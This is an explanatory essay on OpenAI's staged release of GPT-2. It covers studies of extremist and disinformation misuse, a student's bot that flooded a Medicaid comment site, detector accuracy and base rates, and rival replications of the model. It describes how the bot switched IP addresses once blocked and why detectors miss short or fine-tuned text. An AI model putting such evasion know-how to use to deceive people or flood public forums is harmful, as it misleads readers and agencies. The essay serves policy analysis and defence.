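One of OpenAI's research partners, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied terrorism as a possible misuse of GPT-2, which was not among the four misuses OpenAI listed in February. Its researchers collected writings and speeches from white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and generated about 50 texts with each copy.

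The researchers then checked whether the generated texts matched the ideology of their sources. They could not measure ideology directly, so they counted each copy's most distinctive words and used a program to sort the texts by topic. The vocabulary matched, and the texts fell into fairly clear groups. Some texts strayed from the ideology, including one from the white-supremacist copy that attacked Christianity for several lines, probably because its source had set out opponents' arguments to rebut them.

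In November OpenAI summarised the study as showing that "extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse". This slightly overstated the evidence. Specialists at a research institute had produced text in an extremist style, but nobody had tested whether it would persuade or recruit anyone, and extremists who want to spread a manifesto can already copy one. The Middlebury team responded that extremists often try to flood video comments and forums, where quantity matters more than wording, as long as each comment roughly fits the conversation. GPT-2 was better suited to this than to writing a new manifesto.

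### Who OpenAI was watching

Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of individuals with little technical ability who act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consists of people who can program well enough to build something harmful, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims that often work for a state.

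OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, including a few who announced plans to misuse it, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Most of those discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage, which would mean that the company's own warning had created some of the interest in misuse.

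By November some forum users had discussed GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had written any code. It concluded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than it had thought. One obstacle was that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently.

The monitoring revealed almost nothing about the top tier. Solaiman and colleagues considered groups in this tier the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but such groups do not plan in public forums, and OpenAI could not spare significant resources to track them. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it did not name them or describe their experiments in its report. Forum users could download only the smaller models until 5 November, so their inactivity before then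 was at best indirect evidence about the full model.

### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

GPT-2 would be much less useful for deception if websites could recognise machine-written text. When it released the full model, OpenAI also published a detector built from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. In OpenAI's test, the detector correctly classified about 95% of 10,000 passages, half from web pages and half from GPT-2.

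Detection is harder in real conditions. The test passages were several hundred words long, and accuracy dropped on shorter ones, reaching 90% only at around 70 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that. Larger models were also harder to detect. A simpler detector that OpenAI had published in May recognised 88% of the small model's unrestricted output but only 74% of the full model's. In research that Solaiman and colleagues cite, untrained readers identified machine-written text 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 72% of the time with software that highlighted predictable words.

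The biggest problem is that most text online is not fake. Half the passages in OpenAI's test came from GPT-2, but on a real website the share would usually be far smaller. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of these (its sensitivity) but also flags 5% of the posts that people wrote (its false-positive rate). The chance that a flagged post really is synthetic is:

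(sensitivity × share synthetic) ÷ (sensitivity × share synthetic + false-positive rate × share human)

For this detector, that comes to 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%.

| | 95% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 99.9% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts flagged, out of 100 | 95 | about 100 |
| Human posts flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged post is synthetic | 16% | 91% |

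A website that deleted everything the first detector flagged would remove five human-written posts for every synthetic one. This is why OpenAI said in August that a usable system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and it never claimed that its 95% detector could work alone.

The Middlebury team tested the output of its extremist models with the detector that came with Grover, a rival text generator. The detector missed most of the synthetic text but almost never flagged anything a person had written. An unflagged post could therefore still be synthetic, but if the detector flagged even one or two in every hundred posts from a network of accounts, an investigator would have good reason to suspect machine-generated text.

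Large platforms also look at behaviour, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address. They can detect a bot that posts a thousand comments an hour, even if the comments are well written. These defences made GPT-2 less dangerous on sites that had them, but many sites lacked them.

### A thousand comments on Medicaid

US government agencies must invite public comments on many proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. In 2017 about 22 million comments arrived on a proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Analysts later found that simple programs had produced about 96% of them by swapping synonyms in template sentences. The fakes were easy to recognise once anyone looked for the pattern. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, Packt Hub reported a warning from the security research group AI Village that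 nobody could have filtered out the comments if GPT-2 had written them.

Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, tested almost exactly this eight months later. While studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, he had noticed how much the groups valued comment periods and how easily a bot could flood one. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) that he wanted agencies to understand the consequences of their policies.

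In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on 18,896 real comments about other states' changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used free code and an old laptop. The model produced 179,034 comments on a proposal from Idaho. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept nearly half (1,001). Between 26 and 30 October 2019 his bot submitted these to the official website, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. The site began blocking his laptop's internet address after 897 comments, so the bot submitted the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

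Weiss then showed a sample of comments to 108 people who had passed a short test on more obvious examples. They correctly identified comments as bot or human 49.63% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. He had marked each fake with a hidden code, and after the comment period closed, he told the agency which ones to withdraw.

Weiss's use of GPT-2 to write comments is the closest thing to documented misuse of the model. He finished six days before OpenAI published the full version. His work complicates the case for staged release because the small model, which OpenAI had released on the first day as the safe option, was good enough for the task. The comments were on a narrow subject and only a paragraph long, which left little room for the faults that made GPT-2's writing recognizable over nine paragraphs.

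The experiment also had favourable conditions, because Weiss chose the best half of the comments he read and the website had weak defences against bots of any kind. The 2017 flood of comments had already shown that a campaign could overwhelm an agency without a language model. GPT-2 made fake comments harder to find afterwards, a real harm but a narrower one than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

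### After the full release

Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. The years since then are a better test of its danger than the nine months of delay, and no campaign of any size is known to have misused it in that time. *Disinformation at Scale* (2021), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, described what people could do with GPT-2. It noted that anyone could use the model to write millions of messages for little or no money, and that there was very little hope of recognising bots by their writing.

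The lack of known cases does not prove that nobody misused GPT-2. Somebody who ran it on their own computer would have left no record with OpenAI, and a few hundred fake reviews could easily have escaped notice. A campaign on the scale of the 2017 comments would have been harder to hide, since investigators usually find campaigns through the accounts that spread them.

GPT-2's unreliability does not fully explain why so few people misused it. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) models a propagandist's expenses and concludes that even a fairly unreliable language model could save money. For example, if a person takes ten minutes to write a post and one minute to check a machine's draft, the machine saves time whenever more than one draft in ten is usable, and Weiss could use about half. But someone would have had to fine-tune GPT-2 first, and writing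 may not have been the main difficulty. A propagandist also needs convincing accounts and an audience, and GPT-2 could not provide either.

Researchers soon moved on to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. A team at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks, and an article on CSET's website concluded that the newer model looked likely to confirm the fears about GPT-2. The Middlebury researchers also studied GPT-3 and warned that extremists could use its fluent text to radicalise people, as reported in VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don’t stop them*. Even then, large-scale use remained a future risk. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at CSET, told CyberScoop that he did not want to wait until models were "deployed for influence operations at scale" before considering defences.

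Propagandists have since adopted language models widely. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations that had used the company's services. The operators produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have without the models, and mixed it with material made by older methods. None of the operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6. At level 2, an operation is active on several platforms but has not reached real communities.

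The reports from 2026 describe more elaborate operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that generated social media comments about American technology policy. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a fake think tank whose website dated from February 2025. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting it, but they had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the site. Most posts had few views, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of level 3.

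In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the most successful operation the company had yet disrupted. Russians had set up a research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operation was the first to reach level 5, and that its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents. But Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's report also describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under invented journalists' names.

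OpenAI can investigate only people who use its services, so these cases are not a fair sample. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russian campaigns against Ukraine now also use Chinese models.

Some of the most widely seen fakes are no longer text. In October 2026 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the falsehoods to people who asked about them. Two of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe involved AI-generated content, according to *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a report by the fact-checking network EDMO.

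DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. The Cornell researchers had reached much the same conclusion about GPT-2 six years earlier.

Spam and fraud are harder to assess, because a phishing message goes to a private inbox and the victim rarely learns which model, if any, wrote it. Microsoft warned in January 2024 that groups linked to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran were using language models for "social engineering", or tricking people into giving up information or access. It called the techniques "early-stage" (The Next Web, 2024). Scammers in 2026 can use free models that are far better than GPT-2.

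Very little of this activity can be traced to GPT-2. The operations that OpenAI has exposed used ChatGPT, whose models descend from GPT-2 but are far more capable. OpenAI developed those models through its own research and products, and would have done so even if it had never published GPT-2's weights.

### Wrong, or early?

One reading of this record is that the warning was wrong. OpenAI withheld a model because people might misuse it, then published it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody misused it. Altman has since called the worry misplaced. There is little sign that the delay gave everyone time to prepare, which is how a defender might justify it. Eight months after the warning, a government website still accepted a thousand comments from a student's bot, and the best available detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

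The other reading is that OpenAI was right about the dangers of the technology but early in attributing them to GPT-2. Its original list of four misuses was drawn largely from imagination, but its own reports about later models now describe people trying three of them: placing misleading articles in the news, inventing people and institutions, and faking social media posts. The fourth, automated spam and phishing, is plausible but less well documented.

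The second reading fits the evidence better, but it is a weaker defense of OpenAI than it seems. Anyone who gives a warning without a date can always say it was early. Harm from a much stronger model in 2026 also does not justify withholding GPT-2 in 2019, unless GPT-2 was dangerous too. And the forecast of harm from language models has not fully come true. Most of the operations exposed so far reached few people, and the one that reached the highest level relied heavily on human researchers.

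OpenAI misjudged who would go to the trouble of using GPT-2 more than it misjudged what the model could write. The Cornell and Medicaid experiments show that GPT-2 could fool readers if someone selected the output and, in Weiss's case, fine-tuned the model first. But skilled propagandists had other ways to produce text, and the forum users who liked the idea of using GPT-2 lacked the skill. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that someone would eventually offer an easy public service for generating text, which could allow people with no technical ability to misuse it. They could not predict when such a service would appear. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT, three years later.

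## Did withholding the model slow anyone down?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, but two students at Brown University put a model of nearly the same quality online after six months. The delay held back people who could have run a downloaded model but could not train one. A government that wanted such a model would probably have lost only a month or two. The delay also kept the full model from researchers who wanted to work on defences, and some of them built their own version in response.

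### Grover

Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the February announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how soon. Afterwards, it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had progressed, because researchers tend to keep unfinished work private. Five such projects became known between May and September.

| Date (2019) | Project | Parameters of largest model | Published at once | Held back |
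|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | Similar to full GPT-2 | Training code, smaller generators, detectors of all sizes | Larger generators (largest published in September) |
| 6 June | Connor Leahy's copy (Technical University of Munich) | 1.5 billion | Code, two smaller models | Largest model |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | 1.5 billion | Full model, training text | – |
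| August | Megatron (Nvidia) | 8.3 billion | Training code | Model |
| September | CTRL (Salesforce) | 1.6 billion | Full model | – |

Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, and his colleagues first applied to study GPT-2 as research partners of OpenAI, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with the people involved. OpenAI offered them a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights. They decided they could not do useful research on fake news that way, so between April and late May they trained their own models, called Grover, on news articles.

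For a propagandist, Grover was a better tool than GPT-2. Users steered its articles with a headline and a web address, and it needed fewer attempts to produce a realistic one. Readers rated its propaganda-style articles more trustworthy than human-written ones.

Zellers thought it was safe to release the largest generator to the public because his team was also publishing detectors. But he had heard that some colleagues considered such models dangerous, so he held it back to avoid "rub[bing] people the wrong way". Researchers could get it by emailing him, and he checked who they were by searching for their names on Google. His team did publish its training code, which OpenAI had refused to do, and this had a larger effect than people seem to have expected.

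### The student who changed his mind

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish the copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) wrote that he had never used this type of model or chip before. The work took about 200 hours, mostly in a university computer lab in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied the rest of the computing. One of the smaller models he shared was slightly larger than OpenAI's medium model, making it the largest GPT-2-style model then available to the public.

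Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He said OpenAI had made GPT-2 "something magical, something scary", and that copying something scary was "much cooler" than copying something ordinary.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement, and by the next day he had a call with Jack Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than the February post had, using the example of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, he was more worried about the model but still inclined to publish it.

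Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation he admired that works on making superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris began by conceding most of Leahy's argument. He did not think publishing the model would do much direct harm, because a program that made it easier to "generate babbling text" was a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems to come.

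He argued that the developers of those later systems would need time to make them safe, and would be more likely to take it if they could pause without losing their lead or their reputation. Researchers form habits early, on cases where little is at stake. Someone who overrode a hesitant developer in 2019 therefore made hesitating riskier for the next one, even if the first developer was wrong about its own model.

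This changed Leahy's mind at once. He thought people might one day see GPT-2 as an early example of how researchers set norms, and he did not want to be remembered for breaking one. He wanted researchers who were unsure about a new system to be able to say so and take some time without ridicule. He published his reversal on 13 June.

Leahy, who came closest to ending OpenAI's delay in June, had not found OpenAI's evidence of danger sufficient, but he gave way to the argument that the release was a rehearsal. The weakness of this argument is that outsiders must respect a developer's doubts without being able to check whether they are sincere or well founded. If a company were using safety as an excuse to hoard, as Leahy first suspected, deferring to it would be a mistake.

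His copy also turned out to be poor. In the *Addendum* he posted with the reversal, Leahy admitted to several beginner's errors in testing it and gave corrected scores, which OpenAI had helped him work out. The scores measure perplexity, the reciprocal of the probability a model typically gives to the correct next word. On the test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6 and his model's was 109, so GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12% and his model gave it less than 1%. Leahy believed his copy wrote worse than even the small model OpenAI had published in February.

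Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had failed, so withholding it protected almost nobody. He thought someone might still have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and he maintained that its quality did not affect his reasons for withholding it. That is consistent with what Shlegeris had told him. But a failed copy is easier to give up than a working one, and nobody can know what he would have done if it had worked. He later worked with EleutherAI, which set out to build and publish an equivalent of GPT-3 (VentureBeat, *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3*).

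### The copy that worked

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown with no experience of language models, published OpenGPT-2, a copy of GPT-2, on 22 August. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. Because many other people could do the same, they thought it better to give defenders the model too. According to Shevlane, the copy generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 at predicting text, but better than OpenAI's second-largest model.

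OpenAI seems to have slowed copying by withholding its training code, until the Grover team published an alternative. Leahy estimated that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need", but he had to guess many of the training settings, and he later blamed those settings for his model's failure. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted Grover's training code and hardly changed its settings. They trained ten models, and the first was the best. With only two cases, luck may explain part of the difference.

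OpenAI also missed a chance to talk to Gokaslan and Cohen. It had called Leahy within a day, but they wrote to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no answer. They never told OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish. Nobody tried to dissuade them, though a delay that depends on dissuading every capable student will probably fail eventually.

Nvidia's Megatron, also from August, was more than five times as large as GPT-2. Nvidia published the code for splitting the training across many chips but withheld the model. An OpenAI employee attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with Megatron's code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2.

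In September Salesforce published CTRL in full. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to criminals. Users could control CTRL by choosing a style, such as the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hatred with it, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. It had discussed the release with staff at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other organisations, but had not discussed it with OpenAI.

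Some of CTRL's developers defended the decision in a separate paper. They argued that a model's effects depend mostly on how people adapt and use it after release, so people shouldn't try to control those effects through the developer. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer can prevent people from adapting a model by not releasing it.

### What a copy cost

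Outsiders could roughly estimate from the first day how much computing power GPT-2's training took. Howard pointed out in February that the original GPT had been trained on eight GPUs for a month, and that GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. The dollar figures quoted later range from under $10,000 to $500,000, but they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $43,000 | Leahy's estimate of the value of the computing he used |
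| About $50,000 | The Brown team's estimate for training one model at cloud prices |
| $500,000 | The value of the free computing that the Brown students used on ten models |
| Under $10,000 | Gokaslan's estimate for one model, trained on a tight budget for over a month |

The two Brown figures agree, because ten models at $50,000 each come to $500,000. Gokaslan said most of that money was wasted, and he and Cohen soon removed the figure from their post because they thought it misleading. Leahy's amount is close to the price of one model.

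The lowest figure excludes the cost of failed attempts, because Gokaslan was describing someone who already knows the right settings and succeeds on the first try. Leahy used more than four times as much of Google's computing and got a model that hardly worked. In the summer of 2019, a realistic budget for someone starting from Grover's code and allowing for mistakes was probably tens of thousands of dollars, which a company could easily afford but most hobbyists could not.

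The cost of producing a model like GPT-2 then fell sharply. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, compared an estimate of $50,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 with about $250 five years later, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a model in GPT-2's class at around $20, although that probably refers to the smallest version. With costs falling this fast, withholding the model could not have been a permanent defence, but OpenAI had only ever claimed that it would buy time.

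### Why Google paid

All of these projects except Nvidia's ran on Google's computers. Both student teams got their main computing power for training free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends Google's machines to researchers. Leahy had joined the programme without saying what he was working on. The chips he first received did not have enough memory for the full model, and he had more or less given up when Google's staff emailed to ask for feedback. He told them he was trying to copy GPT-2 and would have needed a full "pod", a large cluster of linked chips, and they offered him one.

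Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. Gokaslan gave Shevlane a commercial explanation, which is more convincing. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's graphics chips. For a while in 2019 it was much easier to train a model of GPT-2's size on TPUs, and every such model trained on TPUs was an advertisement for them. Training code written for one kind of chip takes work to move to another, so anyone who wanted to build on the published code would find it easiest to rent TPUs from Google. "GPT-2 was really good marketing for their TPUs," Gokaslan said. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish Megatron's code, which made it easy to train such models on its own chips.

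Google's staff wanted the papers published, but Leahy's announcement had drawn more attention than they liked, so they asked the Brown students to publish quietly.

OpenAI had not planned for this. It was relying largely on the cost of computing to keep others from copying GPT-2 during the delay. But a company that sold computing had a reason to give it away to people who copied famous models, and OpenAI had helped make GPT-2 famous by withholding it.

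### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The dates roughly support both ends of the range. Grover appeared three and a half months after GPT-2, and a determined impostor could probably have persuaded Zellers to send the largest version. CTRL arrived after about seven months. OpenGPT-2, the first comparable model that anyone could download without asking, came out six months and eight days after OpenAI's announcement. That is the best single figure for the delay, so OpenAI protected almost nobody by waiting another two and a half months.

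Misusers lost even less than a six-month delay suggests. OpenAI published its medium model in May and its large one on 20 August, two days before the Brown students released OpenGPT-2. In the Cornell experiment, readers found the full model's news stories only slightly more credible than the large model's. Most of the useful delay therefore ended when OpenAI published the large model, and OpenGPT-2 ended the rest. The delay did nothing to prevent abuse like Max Weiss's fake comments on Medicaid, because he needed only the small model.

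Clark suspects that the slow release backfired by encouraging people to copy GPT-2 to "prove us wrong", and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published it. Leahy, the Grover team and the Brown students were all reacting to the secrecy or the lack of access, which supports his view. Nvidia and Salesforce had other reasons to build large language models.

The copies could shorten the delay, but they could not give misusers the full model any sooner than if OpenAI had published everything on 14 February. A more serious possibility is that OpenAI's caution led other people to publish tools better suited to abuse than GPT-2. Grover is the clearest example, since its developers built it to write fake news after failing to get proper access to OpenAI's model.

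### Who had to wait

By November, Solaiman and colleagues believed the staged release would mainly affect unskilled individuals and capable programmers, the lower two of their three tiers of potential misusers.

The delay made the most difference to people with moderate skill and resources. A programmer who could build a spam tool around a downloaded model might well have lacked the money and the weeks of work needed to train one. Such people had to wait until August, but nobody has shown that any of them were waiting, and they did nothing noticeable with the model once they had it.

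Model weights are little use to someone who can't write the code to run them. Clark later admitted that OpenAI had imagined misuse by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do, although few organisations had comparable skills. In his view, large-scale misuse came only after companies made the technology very simple to use. If so, the lack of an easy tool held back unskilled users in 2019 more than OpenAI's decision to withhold the model did.

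A state could have had its own GPT-2 by the spring. Zellers's team needed about two months, and an assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing could reproduce the results in "a month or two". The GPT-2 paper explained the method, and the computing would have cost a government very little. A state that had already started on a similar model would have needed even less time. The delay was therefore least effective against states, the misusers OpenAI had most reason to fear.

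### What researchers gave up

Most researchers had to wait as long as everyone else. The EFF, an American digital rights group, urged OpenAI to give academics the full model. It pointed to BERT, which Google had published in full less than six months earlier and which had already led to much new research on language. It also worried that OpenAI, a respected laboratory, was endangering the field's habit of openness by acting alone.

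OpenAI's partnerships were a narrow exception. Besides the Cornell and Middlebury teams, the company worked with the University of Oregon on bias and with the University of Texas at Austin on detecting GPT-2's text. The standard agreement allowed a partner to use the model only for an approved project and required a report every four weeks. The partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

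These terms are hard for a university to accept, and they gave a company some control over what independent researchers could publish about its product. Solaiman and colleagues described the negotiations as extensive and acknowledged that the process would be hard to repeat with many partners. Each new partner also made a leak more likely, which they saw as a reason to keep the number small.

Nobody has measured how much research the delay prevented. Some questions did not require the full model. OpenAI's own tests found no significant difference between the large and full versions in their biases about gender, race or religion, so researchers studying these biases could have used the large version from August. The clearest waste was duplicated effort. Students spent months, and Google contributed more than half a million dollars' worth of computing, largely to recreate a model OpenAI already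 had. The field still gained from this work, because the Brown students also published a substitute for OpenAI's training text.

### Whether defenders needed the weights

Zellers disagreed with OpenAI about the risk, telling Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." He argued that if researchers could not study such models, they would have no answer when an adversary built a better one. He pointed to Grover as evidence that the program that writes fake news is also the best defence against it. His team had turned the generator into a detector, and the largest version recognised text from the Grover models with 92% accuracy.

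The restrictions on OpenAI's demonstration show why he wanted more than that. After a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, a separate rule selects one. The rule in OpenAI's demonstration selected only from the most likely words, perhaps the top hundred. Text produced this way never contains a very surprising word, so a detector can recognise it easily. A propagandist could use a different rule, but Zellers's team could not have changed the one in the demonstration, so they would have been testing their detectors on text that was unusually easy to detect.

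OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted him. Its best detector was built from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it worked better than a detector of the same size built from GPT-2. Training such a detector requires many samples of GPT-2's text but not the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May. The largest model's samples were especially useful because a detector trained on them could also recognise the smaller models' text, while one trained on the small model's text did badly on the full model's.

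Samples are not enough for defenders if an attacker fine-tunes the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell to 76%. To prepare for this, defenders have to fine-tune the model themselves, which requires the weights. Zellers was right about this, but it is a reason to give the weights to researchers, not to everyone. OpenAI did share the model with the Texas group for this purpose, but a single group provides little defence.

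Two essays by Stanford researchers in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, went beyond the argument about detectors. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. A bomb kills people whether or not they know about it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop did much less damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to publish the model so that the public would learn to distrust machine-written text. If the company still thought this too risky, he wanted it to at least commit to a release date.

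Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that people can't treat text as they treat photographs, because they use words to tell each other almost everything. He considered how the public might adapt to a flood of convincing fake text. Websites could verify every user, which would threaten anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would create echo chambers. They could write at greater length, but that would work only until a better model could do the same. He expected someone to copy GPT-2 within months and accepted that governments and large companies could build their own, but he thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond.

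Zelikman correctly predicted that others would copy the model, but there is little sign that lawmakers used the time. Zhang's argument has a different weakness, which is that the public doesn't need the weights to learn that machines can write convincing text. Millions of people learned this in February from newspaper reports that OpenAI would not release the weights.

Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that publishing AI research doesn't always help defenders more than it helps misusers, and Shevlane's thesis applies this to Grover. Publication favours defence only if an effective defence exists, researchers can find it by studying the model, and somebody puts it into use. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because the people who find a flaw can usually write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane doubted that fake text did, because websites would have to run everything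 people wrote through a detector and pay for it, and users would have to accept this. Future models might also write so much like people that no detector could tell the difference.

He asked Zellers why the same reasoning would not justify giving the public 1,000 machine guns along with 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that this was a bad idea but said that researchers should be able to examine the guns. Shevlane objected that studying a weapon does not always reveal a defence against it. Zellers conceded that detectors would achieve little unless websites adopted them and the public wanted to tell real news from fake. Grover's detectors had been free to download for five months when Weiss sent the federal Medicaid website his 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposal, and the site accepted all of them.

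## Did the episode change how AI models are released?

Six companies held back AI models in the year after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and two said publicly that they were following OpenAI. But releasing a model in stages did not become standard practice. GPT-2 had its clearest effect on OpenAI, which offered its next language model as an online service. OpenAI cited GPT-2 when it explained this choice, although it also needed the revenue. Developers' release rules in 2026 resemble the 2019 experiment in several ways, but documents connect only some of these similarities to it.

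### The companies that held back

Hugging Face, which at the time made a chatbot and usually published its research in full, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the February 2019 announcement. In May it wrote that it was "aligning" itself with OpenAI and would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Shevlane collected this and seven similar cases.

| Date | Developer | What it held back | Reason, and who gave it |
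|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Hugging Face | Larger GPT-2-style models | Following OpenAI (the company); fairness to OpenAI (an interviewee at the company) |
| June 2019 | Facebook, with Harvard | A 1.4-billion-parameter model used in research on detecting fake text | None recorded |
| July 2019 | Facebook | Pluribus, a poker-playing program | People could cheat at online poker (press report) |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Weights of Megatron | Fear of bad press (an OpenAI employee) |
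| 2019 | AI21, an Israeli company | A GPT-2-style model | Respect for colleagues (the company) |
| November 2019 | Microsoft | Part of the code for DialoGPT, a chatbot | Replies might cause offence (the company) |
| January 2020 | Google | Weights of Meena, a chatbot | Safety and bias (the company) |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Weights of Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters | Concern about text generation (an OpenAI employee) |

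The evidence of OpenAI's influence is strong only for Hugging Face and AI21, which named OpenAI in writing at the time. For Nvidia and Turing-NLG, the evidence comes from an OpenAI employee, who had an incentive to believe that the company's example mattered. The chatbot makers also had the precedent of Microsoft's Tay. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Twitter users manipulated Tay into posting abuse in 2016, and Microsoft had to withdraw it and apologise. Facebook's poker program did not involve a language model.

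The two companies that clearly followed OpenAI seem to have done so out of courtesy rather than fear of GPT-2. AI21 wrote that people overemphasised the risk of fake news and that it doubted anyone could suppress the technology, but that it would follow OpenAI's lead "for now" out of respect for people who had thought hard about the problem. The Hugging Face interviewee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. Such courtesy is easier when the wait is short, and both companies had committed to wait only until OpenAI published the full model, which it did in November.

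Reputation was probably a more lasting motive. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had "changed the press dynamics" by talking loudly about harm, so that other developers could no longer present a new AI system as purely good news. Shevlane adds that companies were better placed than universities to act on concerns about reputation. They review papers before publication, and they employ lawyers, publicists and policy staff who worry about risk and talk to their counterparts elsewhere. But managers can also use the review process to protect the company. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a researcher there, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, and Gebru left in the dispute that followed.

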